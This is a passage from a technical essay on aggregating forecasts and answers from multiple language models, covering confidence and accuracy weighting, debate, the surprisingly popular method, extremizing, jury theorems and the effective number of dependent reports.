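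Agrawal and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing it with random choice when there was no majority. Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 89.0% on ARC, which has school science questions, and from about 81% to 84.9% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, after the models had debated their answers. On six subjects from the MMLU exam, Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 points, but their individual results average a gain of only 2 points, from 54.5% to 56.5%. Their largest gain was on GSM8K without debate, from 47.9% to 70%. It is hard to interpret because 70% is also the upper bound they list for any selection rule, and a variant of the method exceeded that bound with 71%.

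These improvements are useful for a method that needs little computation, but choosing at random is a weak baseline. When the three models each gave three answers to the GSM8K problems without debate, the method got 77.2% right, while the strongest model alone got 82.6% with nine answers. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method's advantage also shrinks when many samples are available, because a clear majority then emerges more often.

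Answers can be weighted by each model's past performance instead of its stated confidence. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called confidence-weighted consensus. Other models grade each model's earlier answers in each subject and attach an uncertainty to the grade. An aggregating model then reads the new answers together with these records and writes a combined answer. On a test covering nine scientific subjects, this method scored 13.0% higher than the single models did on average. A plain majority vote gained 5.0%, and a vote weighted by confidence gained 3.7%.

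The records probably don't explain most of that difference. Mixture-of-Agents, which also writes a combined answer but has no such records, gained 13.4%, although it used almost three times as many tokens. Writing a new answer may therefore matter more than weighting the old ones. The records do have some effect, because the method that uses them did worse than the average single model with only one round of grading and improved with more rounds. But this is evidence for weighting models by their past accuracy, not by their stated confidence.

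### InfoDelphi: forecasters with different documents

A better test of confidence would give the sources different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with a system called InfoDelphi. They took 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and collected up to 30 short documents for each. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all received the half of the documents that best matched the question's keywords, and the system divided the rest among them, so each copy saw about two-thirds of the documents. Each copy gave a probability with a short explanation, read what the other two had written, and then forecast again.

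InfoDelphi combines the final forecasts with the formula

L = Σ |ℓⱼ| ℓⱼ / Σ |ℓⱼ|,

where ℓⱼ is the log-odds of forecast j and L is the log-odds of the result. The weight of each forecast is its distance from 50% on the log-odds scale, so extreme forecasts count for more. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, combine to 0.86. An equal-weight average of their log-odds gives 0.71, and an ordinary average of the probabilities gives 0.65.

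Li and colleagues also explain why dividing the documents should help. They treat each forecaster's error as a mixture of a part due to shared documents, with weight ρ, and a part due to private ones, with weight 1 − ρ. If these parts are independent, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

ρ²σ²_pub / (ρ²σ²_pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²_priv),

where σ²_pub and σ²_priv are the variances of the two parts. With equal variances, the correlation is 1 if all documents are shared and 0.5 if half of them are. Li and colleagues accept that this is only approximate, because documents about the same question tend to overlap.

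| Version of the system | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full InfoDelphi | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Equal weights | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| No second forecast | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Forecasters exchange probabilities but not explanations | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| One forecaster with all documents, reasoning step by step | 0.216 | 69.9% |

The main evidence for weighting by extremity is that the full system scored 0.178 and the equal-weight version scored 0.196, but the two differ in more than their weights. The equal-weight version averages probabilities, while the full system averages log-odds, and in the example above that change alone moves the result from 0.65 to 0.71. The difference in scores may also be partly luck. Over three runs with the same model, the full system's Brier score averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the run that scored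 0.178 was a fairly good one. Removing explanations worsened the score to 0.211, a larger change than equal weighting made.

Li and colleagues justify the weights by showing that extreme forecasts were more accurate. Accuracy rose from 62.7% in the quarter of forecasts closest to 50% to 94.7% in the quarter furthest from it, and the Brier score fell from 0.235 to 0.052. This is good evidence that the forecasters' confidence was informative. A calibrated forecaster who starts at even odds can only move far from 50% by learning something, so an extreme forecast can in principle indicate evidence.

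However, the quartiles mix easy and hard questions. On an easy question, all three forecasters may make extreme forecasts and be right, so the weights make little difference. The weights matter when forecasters disagree about the same question, but Li and colleagues do not report how often the more extreme forecaster is right in those cases. Some of the accuracy at the extremes may also come from documents that gave away the answer. In one of their examples, a forecaster cites a Polymarket page that already shows the outcome.

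Their own data also cast doubt on the idea that better private evidence makes a forecaster more extreme. The forecasts were on average about 36 percentage points from 50%, an average confidence of about 86%, whether the forecasters had private documents or all saw the same ones. Confidence was no lower when each forecaster saw only two-thirds of the material. Private documents did make the forecasters confident in different answers, so their forecasts had 1.7 times the variance.

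No version of InfoDelphi weighted the forecasts by the evidence each forecaster held, although Li and colleagues knew which documents each one received and how well those documents matched the question. They mention learned weights as a possible replacement for self-reported confidence but leave them to future work. The experiment therefore supports giving some weight to confidence, but it can't show whether weighting by confidence works better or worse than weighting by provenance.

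One example shows how much the explanations contributed. Three forecasters estimated the probability that buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of digital tokens. Two had reports of heavy demand and gave 97% and 93%. The third had the sale page, which showed commitments of $276 million, and gave 1%. These first forecasts average 64%, and the InfoDelphi formula gives 45%. Maximum-confidence selection would have correctly chosen the third forecast. But the other two forecasters also changed their forecasts to 1% after reading the third's explanation, so no weighting rule was needed.

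Discussion did not help when all the documents supported the same answer. On a question about whether Israel would strike Iran by the end of November 2025, all three forecasters had reports of strikes in June and gave a probability of 98%. After reading one another's explanations, they raised it to more than 99%. The market resolved to no, and the forecasters had probably misunderstood what the question counted as a strike.

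### Confidence in debates

In a debate, each side has a reason to sound sure, but models seem to be overconfident in private too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of three rounds, the models privately estimated their probability of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% in the first round to 83.3% in the last, although the two sides' estimates should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

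Some of the initial overconfidence could come from a model's belief that it is stronger than its opponent. But when models debated copies of themselves, their confidence of winning still started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50% on average but rose to 57.1%. Both debaters could read the earlier speeches, so it is hard to see what evidence could have justified both becoming more confident. The models are now more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but a selection rule should not treat a debater's confidence in its own case as evidence for that case.

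A debater's role can also change what its confidence means. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one built an argument and the other checked it. They used token probabilities to detect serious reasoning failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.804 for the agent that built the argument and 0.634 for the one that checked it. Comparing the two agents' confidence directly would therefore be a mistake, even if both were copies of the same model.

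Judges can respond to how sure an answer sounds. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare summaries of the same document, mostly paraphrases with equivalent content. Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone, without changing the facts, moved between 4% and 11% of the decisions towards it, depending on the judge.

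Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made the effect larger, at 8% to 14%. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that the judges gave extra credit for an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency. The effect almost disappeared, at 0% to 2%, when the judges first had to write notes quoting the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Judges using this method also declared far more ties, which is the correct response to equivalent summaries. The experiment does not show whether they would be as good at recognising a summary that really was better. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

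The effect of confidence on groups of judges is clearer for people than for models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading the debate. Among people judging alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

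Confidence rose more in the group that heard only one side (from 57 to 73) than in the group that read a debate (from 58 to 68). Choosing between people from the two groups by confidence would therefore tend to favour those with the worse evidence. Among people who had read debates, confidence was a much better guide. About 61% of their judgments were right overall, compared with 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85.

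Carro and colleagues then sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. With equal votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. The increase was 19.4 points in both cases, so it came from the debate rather than the weights. Weighting improved the final accuracy by 2.8 points, or two of the 72 groups.

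No method of combining several model judges significantly raised accuracy from their first answer to their last. With weighted voting, accuracy went from 52.5% to 55.3% for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.1% to 62.1% for seven. For seven judges from different models, reading the debate lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it significantly, to 64.3%.

These results are weaker evidence about model judges in general than they might seem, because Carro and colleagues put a true or false belief about the topic into each judge's prompt to imitate people with prior opinions. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges with a true belief were right 97% of the time after the debate and judges with a false one 4% of the time, so the outcome of a vote depended mostly on which belief the majority had received. Taking confidence into account could do little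 to correct this, because confidence hardly differed between the two groups. Among judges in the minority, average confidence was 81.5 for those with a true belief and 78.7 for those with a false one.

The small difference was in the right direction, but discussion did not preserve it. Minority judges with a true belief changed their answer 29.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% for those with a false belief, although this difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues think debate may have helped the models so little because the models probably already knew the relevant facts. Debate may be more useful when it gives a judge new information, such as passages from a text that only the debaters can see.

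## Weighting forecasters who know different things

Statisticians have long studied how to combine human forecasts based on different evidence. Much of their theory assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, so that forecasters differ only in what they know. Language models are often miscalibrated, but the theory is still useful because it gives exact weights for each source and shows what information about the evidence is needed to calculate them.

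### The partial information framework

Forecasters can disagree because they make random errors or because they have different information. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, develop a theory in which all disagreement comes from information. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster with information F reports

X = E[Y | F],

the expected value of Y given F, which for a yes/no event is its probability. F includes only the information that the forecaster uses. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of someone who predicts a president's re-election from the economy alone. This person may have read many polls, but F contains only economic indicators.

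In this framework, the more a forecaster knows, the more their forecasts vary from question to question. The proof is short:

1. The average forecast equals the base rate, so E[X] = E[Y].
2. Once F is fixed, X is fixed too and the expected value of Y is X, so E[XY] = E[X²].
3. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how closely they move together, is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. By the first two steps this equals E[X²] − E[X]², which is the variance of X.

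Therefore, the variance of a calibrated forecaster's reports equals their covariance with the outcome, Var(X) = Cov(X, Y), and the forecaster's expected Brier score is Var(Y) − Var(X). In the earlier rain example, the outcome has a variance of 0.21. The reports of the forecaster who always says 30% have a variance of zero, and those of the colleague with satellite images have a variance of 0.12, so their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, as before.

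Extra information can only increase the variance of a forecaster's forecasts. If one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, the extra information raises the forecast on some questions and lowers it on others, which adds variance without changing the mean. The variance can't exceed that of the outcome itself, and only a forecaster who always knows the answer can reach that limit.

One can calculate the variance of forecasts before learning any outcomes, but it measures information only if the forecasters are calibrated. In the filing example, suppose profits rise for half of the companies. Model A, which has the filing, reports a probability of 80% or 20% that profits will rise, so its variance is 0.09. Model B, which has old news, reports 95% or 5%, so its variance is 0.20. By this measure, B appears to have more than twice as much information as A. The covariance with the outcome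 is 0.09 for A and only 0.02 for B, which reveals B's overconfidence, but calculating it requires the outcomes. If someone used those outcomes to correct B's reports to 55% and 45%, its variance would drop to 0.0025. InfoDelphi gives larger weights to extreme forecasts, so it also risks favoring an overconfident model.

Satopää and colleagues tested the framework on two sets of human forecasts. One came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast international political events. In the other, 416 undergraduates guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. Methods based on the framework were more accurate on both sets than standard methods that treat disagreement as random error. All the students saw the same photographs, so if their guesses differed because of information, they must have used different parts of what they saw. A record of what each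 student had access to would not have shown this.

### One coin flip or two

The right way to combine two forecasts can depend on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. Two forecasters see heads and estimate the probability that the coin is the two-headed one. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and each forecaster correctly reports 2/3.

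If the two forecasters watched the same flip, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, they have two pieces, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the combined answer is 4/5. Each forecaster is calibrated and honestly reports 2/3 in both cases, so no formula that uses only the two reports can be right in both. One more bit of information, whether they watched the same flip, is enough to determine the right answer.

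A long record of forecasts could also reveal this fact. Forecasters who always watch the same flip give identical reports. If they watch separate flips, their reports differ in a quarter of the rounds, because half of the draws produce the fair coin and two flips of it differ half the time. In general, the covariance between two calibrated forecasters' reports measures how much their information overlaps. If one knows everything the other knows, the covariance equals the variance of the less informed forecaster's reports. However, a record only helps if the overlap stays the same, and a model with a search tool may read the same page as another model on one question and a different page on the next.

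### Why averages are too timid

An average can't go beyond the highest and lowest forecasts, even when the forecasters have separate evidence pointing the same way. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), Satopää describes two doctors who examine the same patient. One sees only a scan and the other only a blood test. Neither finds anything wrong, and both report a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Any average of their forecasts is 90%, but someone who saw both results should be more confident. If half of such patients are healthy and the tests are independent given the patient's health, the probability based on both results is almost 99%. But if 90% of such patients are healthy, neither result has changed the probability, and 90% is correct.

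Satopää argues that averaging goes wrong by counting private information too little, rather than by counting shared information too many times, as people sometimes say. Suppose people in some group weigh 70 kg on average, and two forecasters estimate the weight of one of them. Both know a fact that adds 3 kg, and each also knows a private fact that adds another 3 kg, so they both estimate 76 kg. With all three facts, the estimate would be 79 kg. The average of their two estimates is still 76 kg, which counts the shared fact in full and each private fact at half its value.

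A rule that sees only the two estimates can't separate the shared part from the private parts, but it can do better than the average. It can add up how far each estimate is from 70 kg and multiply the total by a weight w. The average corresponds to w = 1/2. With w = 1 the rule counts the private facts in full and the shared fact twice, which gives 82 kg. If both forecasters' estimates have variance V and their covariance is C, the best weight is

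w = V / (V + C).

If the shared and private facts vary equally from person to person, C is half of V, w is 2/3 and the estimate is 78 kg. The best rule therefore overcounts the shared fact, because doing so loses less of the private ones. As the overlap grows until C equals V, w falls to 1/2 and averaging becomes correct.

Satopää and colleagues estimate such weights from the forecasts alone, which requires the same forecasters to answer several related questions. They warn that small errors in the estimated variances can cause large errors in the weights. This is most likely when the forecasters have nearly the same information, because the weights then depend on small differences between them. Their method limits how sensitive the weights can be to such errors.

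For probabilities, a simpler correction is extremizing, which moves the average away from 50%. One common form averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than 1. In the coin example, the right factor is 2 if the forecasters watched separate flips and 1 if they watched the same one. Satopää and colleagues note that forecasters used extremizing for years without much theory, choosing the factor that had worked on past data. They cite a study in which it improved forecasts of international events. In their framework, the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

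Extremizing can go badly wrong when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both report 20%. Each has found evidence for the event, and together their evidence raises its probability to 54%. Extremizing with a factor of 2 gives 6%, because it moves the forecast away from 50% when it should move it away from 5%. Extremizing also makes overconfidence worse. Many of the language models in the experiments above were already too sure of their answers, so extremizing their raw reports would be a mistake.

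### Adding independent evidence

When the forecasters' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, there is an exact formula, usually credited to Bordley (1982). It extends the earlier rule for two sources to any number n:

L = Σ ℓⱼ − (n − 1) ℓ₀,

where ℓⱼ is the log-odds of forecast j, ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the prior and L is the log-odds of the combined forecast. As in the rule for two sources, the subtraction leaves only one copy of the prior. With a prior of 50%, ℓ₀ is zero and the log-odds simply add.

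To apply this to the filing example, we assume an even prior and a record of past answers in which B was right 55% of the time. The table gives the results both with this figure and with the 95% that B states.

| Reports | Log-odds of A's answer | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree, B counted at 55% | 1.39 + 0.20 = 1.59 | 83% |
| A and B disagree, B counted at 55% | 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19 | 77% |
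| A and B agree, B counted at 95% | 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33 | 99% |
| A and B disagree, B counted at 95% | 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.56 | 17% |

With the corrected figure, the formula always chooses A's answer, so it is right 80% of the time, the same as selection by access. The old news only changes how sure one should be, and it improves the Brier score only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.159. With B's stated confidence, the formula chooses B's answer whenever the two disagree and is right only 55% of the time, no better than maximum-confidence selection, even though the formula is the right one for independent evidence.

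The 83% and 77% also depend on the old news and the filing being independent. If the filing contains everything in the old news, B adds nothing and the probability is 80% whether B agrees or not. A real company probably falls between these cases, because its filing covers some of what the press has already reported.

The formula allows several weak sources to outweigh a strong one. If seven models like B had independent evidence and all disagreed with A, their combined log-odds would be 7 × 0.20 = 1.40, just above A's 1.39. Siding with the seven would be correct if each had read an unrelated news story, but a bad mistake if they had all read the same one.

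### Learning the weights from past outcomes

A rule for combining forecasts may be able to learn which forecasters share evidence without access to the evidence itself. Babichenko and Garber's *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) studies a setting with several independent pieces of evidence, where each forecaster sees some of them. Each forecaster sees the same kinds of evidence every time, as a weather agency might keep using the same instruments. The rule is given only the forecasts and, afterwards, the outcomes.

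Since independent evidence adds on the log-odds scale, the best combination is a weighted sum of how far each forecast's log-odds are from the prior's. A rule for learning the weights can start with arbitrary values and adjust them after each outcome to reduce its log loss. Babichenko and Garber prove that this rule approaches the accuracy of someone who sees all the evidence, provided that different combinations of evidence always lead to different sets of forecasts. That condition requires at least as many forecasters as pieces of evidence. The rule's average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. If the base rate changes over time, the rule also needs the base rate for each question as an input.

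One of the paper's examples shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Yes and no start out equally likely, and each of three signals points to the right answer 75% of the time. One forecaster sees signals 1 and 2, and the other sees signals 2 and 3. If signals 1 and 3 point to no and signal 2 points to yes, each forecaster sees one signal on each side and reports 50%, but all three signals together give a 25% probability of yes. If every signal is reversed, both forecasters still report 50%, but the correct probability is 75%. These two cases make up about 19% of questions, and no amount of past data can distinguish them because the forecasters' reports are the same in both.

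Adding a third forecaster who sees only signal 2 would solve the problem. The best weights are then 1, 1 and −1. In the case where the right answer is 25%, the new forecaster reports 75%, or log-odds of 1.10. The other two contribute zero, so the total is −1.10, which is 25%. The new forecaster's weight is negative because subtracting this report removes the extra copy of the evidence the other two share, not because the forecaster is inaccurate.

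Like weights based on past accuracy, these suit a system with fixed data feeds better than one that retrieves different documents for every question.

### Asking forecasters about one another

Forecasters can also reveal who knows more by predicting what the others will say, which can work even on a single question with no past data. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

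Their approach can select the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the standard example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people say "yes" and expect 95% of others to agree. The remaining 20% know the answer is "no" but expect 80% to say "yes", because they know Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually say "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it.

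This works because people who are unsure of the answer are also unsure how many others will give it. Suppose everyone would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 80% say yes if it is not. Someone who thinks yes is 75% likely to be right should predict that 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80% = 95% of people will say yes. Every reasonable prediction lies between 80% and 100%. If the answer is no, the actual share is 80%, so the share saying yes can't be higher than predicted. If the answer is yes, the actual share is 100%, so it can't be lower. Comparing the actual share with the predicted share therefore identifies the right answer even though most people have it wrong.

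Prelec and colleagues' method works only if people have a good idea of how others would vote in each case, and an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes crowds in which some evidence is "widely known" and other evidence is "concentrated in small groups". A rule for such crowds has to find the small groups. Prelec and colleagues show that choosing the most popular or the most confident answer can fail even under the assumptions their method needs.

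In tests with people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, according to MIT. It made 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that most applications have been to factual questions like these, and only a few to future events.

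Palley and Soll (2019) apply a similar idea to numerical estimates in a method called pivoting. Each forecaster gives an estimate and predicts the average estimate of the others. Forecasters know the shared information but can't predict which way other people's private information will point, so their predictions mostly reflect what is shared. In its simplest form, pivoting moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the distance between them:

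combined estimate = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄),

where x̄ is the average estimate and z̄ is the average prediction about others. In the weight example, each forecaster says 76 kg but expects the other to say 73 kg, because the shared fact adds 3 kg to the 70 kg average. Pivoting gives 76 + 3 = 79 kg, which is exactly what someone with all three facts would say. The best rule without the predictions gave 78 kg. With more than two forecasters, the simple form usually moves too little if everyone's private information is independent, but it still moves in the right direction.

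*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses models' predictions of each other's answers to evaluate and train language models when trusted answers are scarce. One model is given two others' answers to earlier questions and predicts how one of them will answer a new question. The other model's answer is scored by how much it improves that prediction. An answer can therefore score well without anyone checking whether it is right. But the answers of two models with the same misconception can also help predict each other, so a high score does not always mean that an answer rests on good evidence.

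### Tests on language models

Experiments that apply these ideas to choosing among language models' answers have had mixed results. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report consistent gains over majority voting. They begin with the best weights for models that err independently. If a question has K options and a model is right with probability x, the weight is

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

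With two options, this is the log-odds weight given earlier. With four options, a model that is right 55% of the time has a weight of 1.30, compared with 2.48 for one that is right 80% of the time. The weaker model counts for much more than it does with two options, because its mistakes are spread over three wrong answers and are less likely to match another model's.

These weights require the models' accuracies, which Ai and colleagues estimate without any correct answers by looking at how often the models agree. If two models err independently on questions with two options, they agree with probability

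x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

Three models give three such equations, one for each pair. Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. If all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%. The method finds the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement between all pairs.

The main test used GPT-4o, Phi-4 and smaller Qwen and Llama models, all now quite old. The questions came from UltraFeedback, where the task is to pick the better of two responses; from the MMLU exam; and from ARMMAN, an Indian health programme that wants to predict whether mothers will listen to its next phone message.

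| Questions | Majority vote | Weights estimated from agreement | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The improvements over majority voting are small but real. Out of almost 110,000 questions on MMLU, the weights corrected 1,821 of the majority's mistakes and introduced 659 new ones. The best single model did better still on MMLU, but nobody could have identified it with certainty without knowing some of the correct answers.

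Part of the advantage may come from ties. Four voters often split two against two on a question with two options, and the majority rule then chooses at random. In a simulation of four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, Ai and colleagues found that the best weights raised accuracy from 85% to 91%. Those weights give the same answers as a majority vote in which the most accurate model breaks ties, so knowing which model is best would be enough to get the whole improvement.

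The largest gain also seems to come from finding one good model. On the ARMMAN questions, a group with Phi-4 and three weaker models scored 70.1% with a majority vote and 84.3% with estimated weights. Three other groups that included Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 also scored 84.3%, so the weighted vote probably just matched Phi-4's answers. A second way of estimating the models' accuracies gave the same group only 68.5%, below the majority vote. The estimates can therefore fail badly even when one model is clearly better than the rest.

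Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gains from any of five rules for combining answers, including the surprisingly popular method. They asked five open models, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters, yes/no or true/false questions from four sets. They also asked the models what percentage of language models would give each answer. They applied the rules to 25 samples from each model and to the pooled samples from all five. The table gives the results for repeated samples from one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B.

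| Questions | Average single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| BoolQ (factual questions) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 65.0% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 49.3% | 45.4% | 50.4% |

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. The Com2Sense figures can be right only if, on the questions where the majority was wrong, an average of at least 40% of the samples were correct. That is a very even split for models whose most common answer hardly changed with the randomness setting. On the expert questions, reversing the surprisingly popular choice gave 80% accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal favors wrong answers there, but the models were wrong on the great majority of these questions, so almost any rule that reversed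 their answers would have done well.

The models were good at predicting how other models would vote, but there doesn't seem to have been a minority that knew the answer and expected the others to get it wrong. Repeated samples from one model are especially unlikely to contain such a minority, because they all draw on the same knowledge. The forecasting questions were about events after the models' training, and the models received no documents about them. If none of the models had useful evidence, any rule should produce accuracy near 50%.

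The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ai and colleagues compare their method with a majority vote among different models, and prove that a majority vote is already the best rule when all sources are equally accurate and err independently. Repeated samples from one model are equally accurate by construction, so weights can't help. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also had only 35 expert questions and 100 in each of the other sets. With 100 questions and an accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a one-point improvement like those in *Beyond Majority Voting* would be too small to detect.

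The methods also use different information about the other models. Ai and colleagues calculate how often each pair of models gives the same answers over thousands of questions, rather than asking any model to predict the others. These statistics mostly show which models are accurate in general. An imitation of the surprisingly popular method based on them did worse than a majority vote in all 16 groups of models on MMLU and better in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback. In both papers, the models received the same questions and no separate documents, so neither paper tests whether such methods can find the one model that has the right document for a particular question.

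Ai and colleagues also propose an inverse version of the surprisingly popular method. Suppose models 1 and 2 are always right and models 3 and 4 guess. When both guessers are wrong on a question with two options, the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular method gives little weight to the agreement between models 1 and 2, because it was predictable, and picks the wrong answer. The inverse version uses their regular agreement as evidence of accuracy and picks the right one. But two models that always read the same outdated story would agree just as regularly, and the inverse version would give their answers extra weight too.

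## Reports that share the same evidence

Two models that rely on the same outdated story often agree, and most rules for combining answers count that agreement as independent support. This double counting can make a group of sources look far more reliable than it is.

A group of reports from one evidence root should usually count for more than a single report but less than the same number of independent reports. A second reader may notice something in a document that the first one missed. The right weight depends on how much of the error comes from the document and how much from the readers.

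### Juries with common evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic argument for asking more people. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same evidence, and that the truth affects their votes only through that evidence.

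Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty, and the first ten jurors vote to acquit. We would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. The votes are therefore not independent given the truth, because if they were, we could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

In Dietrich and List's model, an ideal reader of the evidence would reach the right verdict with probability t. Each juror independently agrees with the ideal reader with probability p, which is above one half. If M is the probability that most jurors agree with the ideal reader, the majority is right with probability

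t × M + (1 − t) × (1 − M).

The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading but most jurors misread it and so reach the right verdict by luck. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the majority's accuracy approaches t. With t = 0.9 and p = 0.7, one juror is right 66% of the time and a jury of eleven is right 84% of the time, but no jury can do better than 90%. If jurors who are right 66% of the time voted independently given the truth, a jury of 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

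A larger jury therefore corrects mistakes in reading the evidence, but not faults in the evidence itself. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous guilty vote in this example can't raise the probability of guilt above 90%. If a conviction requires 95%, a unanimous vote would not be enough, however large the jury.

Many copies of a language model that read the same document are much like this jury, but they may be worse off. Dietrich and List assume that jurors misread the evidence independently. Copies of one model may all misread it in the same way, in which case a larger group might not even get closer to the ideal reading.

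### The effective number of reports

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For numerical estimates, this smaller number is easy to work out if all the errors have the same variance v and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ:

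1. The sum of m errors has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv. Each error contributes its own variance v, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρv.
2. Taking the average divides this by m², which gives v[1 + ρ(m − 1)]/m.
3. The average of n independent reports has variance v/n.
4. The two variances are equal when n = m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)).

This n is the effective number of reports. It equals m if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In between, it never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, two reports are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten to 1.82, and no number of reports to more than 2.

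Bara derives the same formula from a model of how reports come about. An evidence root, such as a company memo, differs from the truth by an error with variance σ². Each reader of the memo then adds a separate reading error with variance ν². Two reports on the same memo share only the memo's error, so

ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

More readings average out the reading errors but not the memo's error. A second reading is therefore well worth having when the readers are careless (ν² is large and ρ is low), but adds nothing when they read perfectly (ρ is 1).

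Readers may also make the same mistakes. If their reading errors have a correlation of γ, the formula becomes

ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²).

Bara measured these quantities for a small Claude model that read memos about fictional companies. The memo's own error made up 33% of the total variance, so 32 reports on one memo would have been worth 2.85 independent reports if the model's reading errors had been independent. But the reading errors had a correlation of 0.719, which raises ρ from 0.33 to 0.81. The 32 reports were therefore worth only 1.22 independent reports, so the 31 after the first added just 0.22.

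### Why the reports do not reveal their ancestry

To use the effective number, one has to know which reports share a root. Bara proves that the reports themselves can't always reveal this. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say yes. If one is a copy of the other, the probability of yes is 70%. If they are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

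As with the coin flips in the last section, no rule that sees only the reports can be right in both cases. For reports with accuracy p, the two correct answers differ by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / [p² + (1 − p)²],

and any rule must be wrong by at least half of this in one of the cases. Here the gap is 14.5 percentage points, so the error is at least 7.2 points. A compromise of 77% keeps the worst error as small as possible, but it is wrong in both cases. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help on average either.

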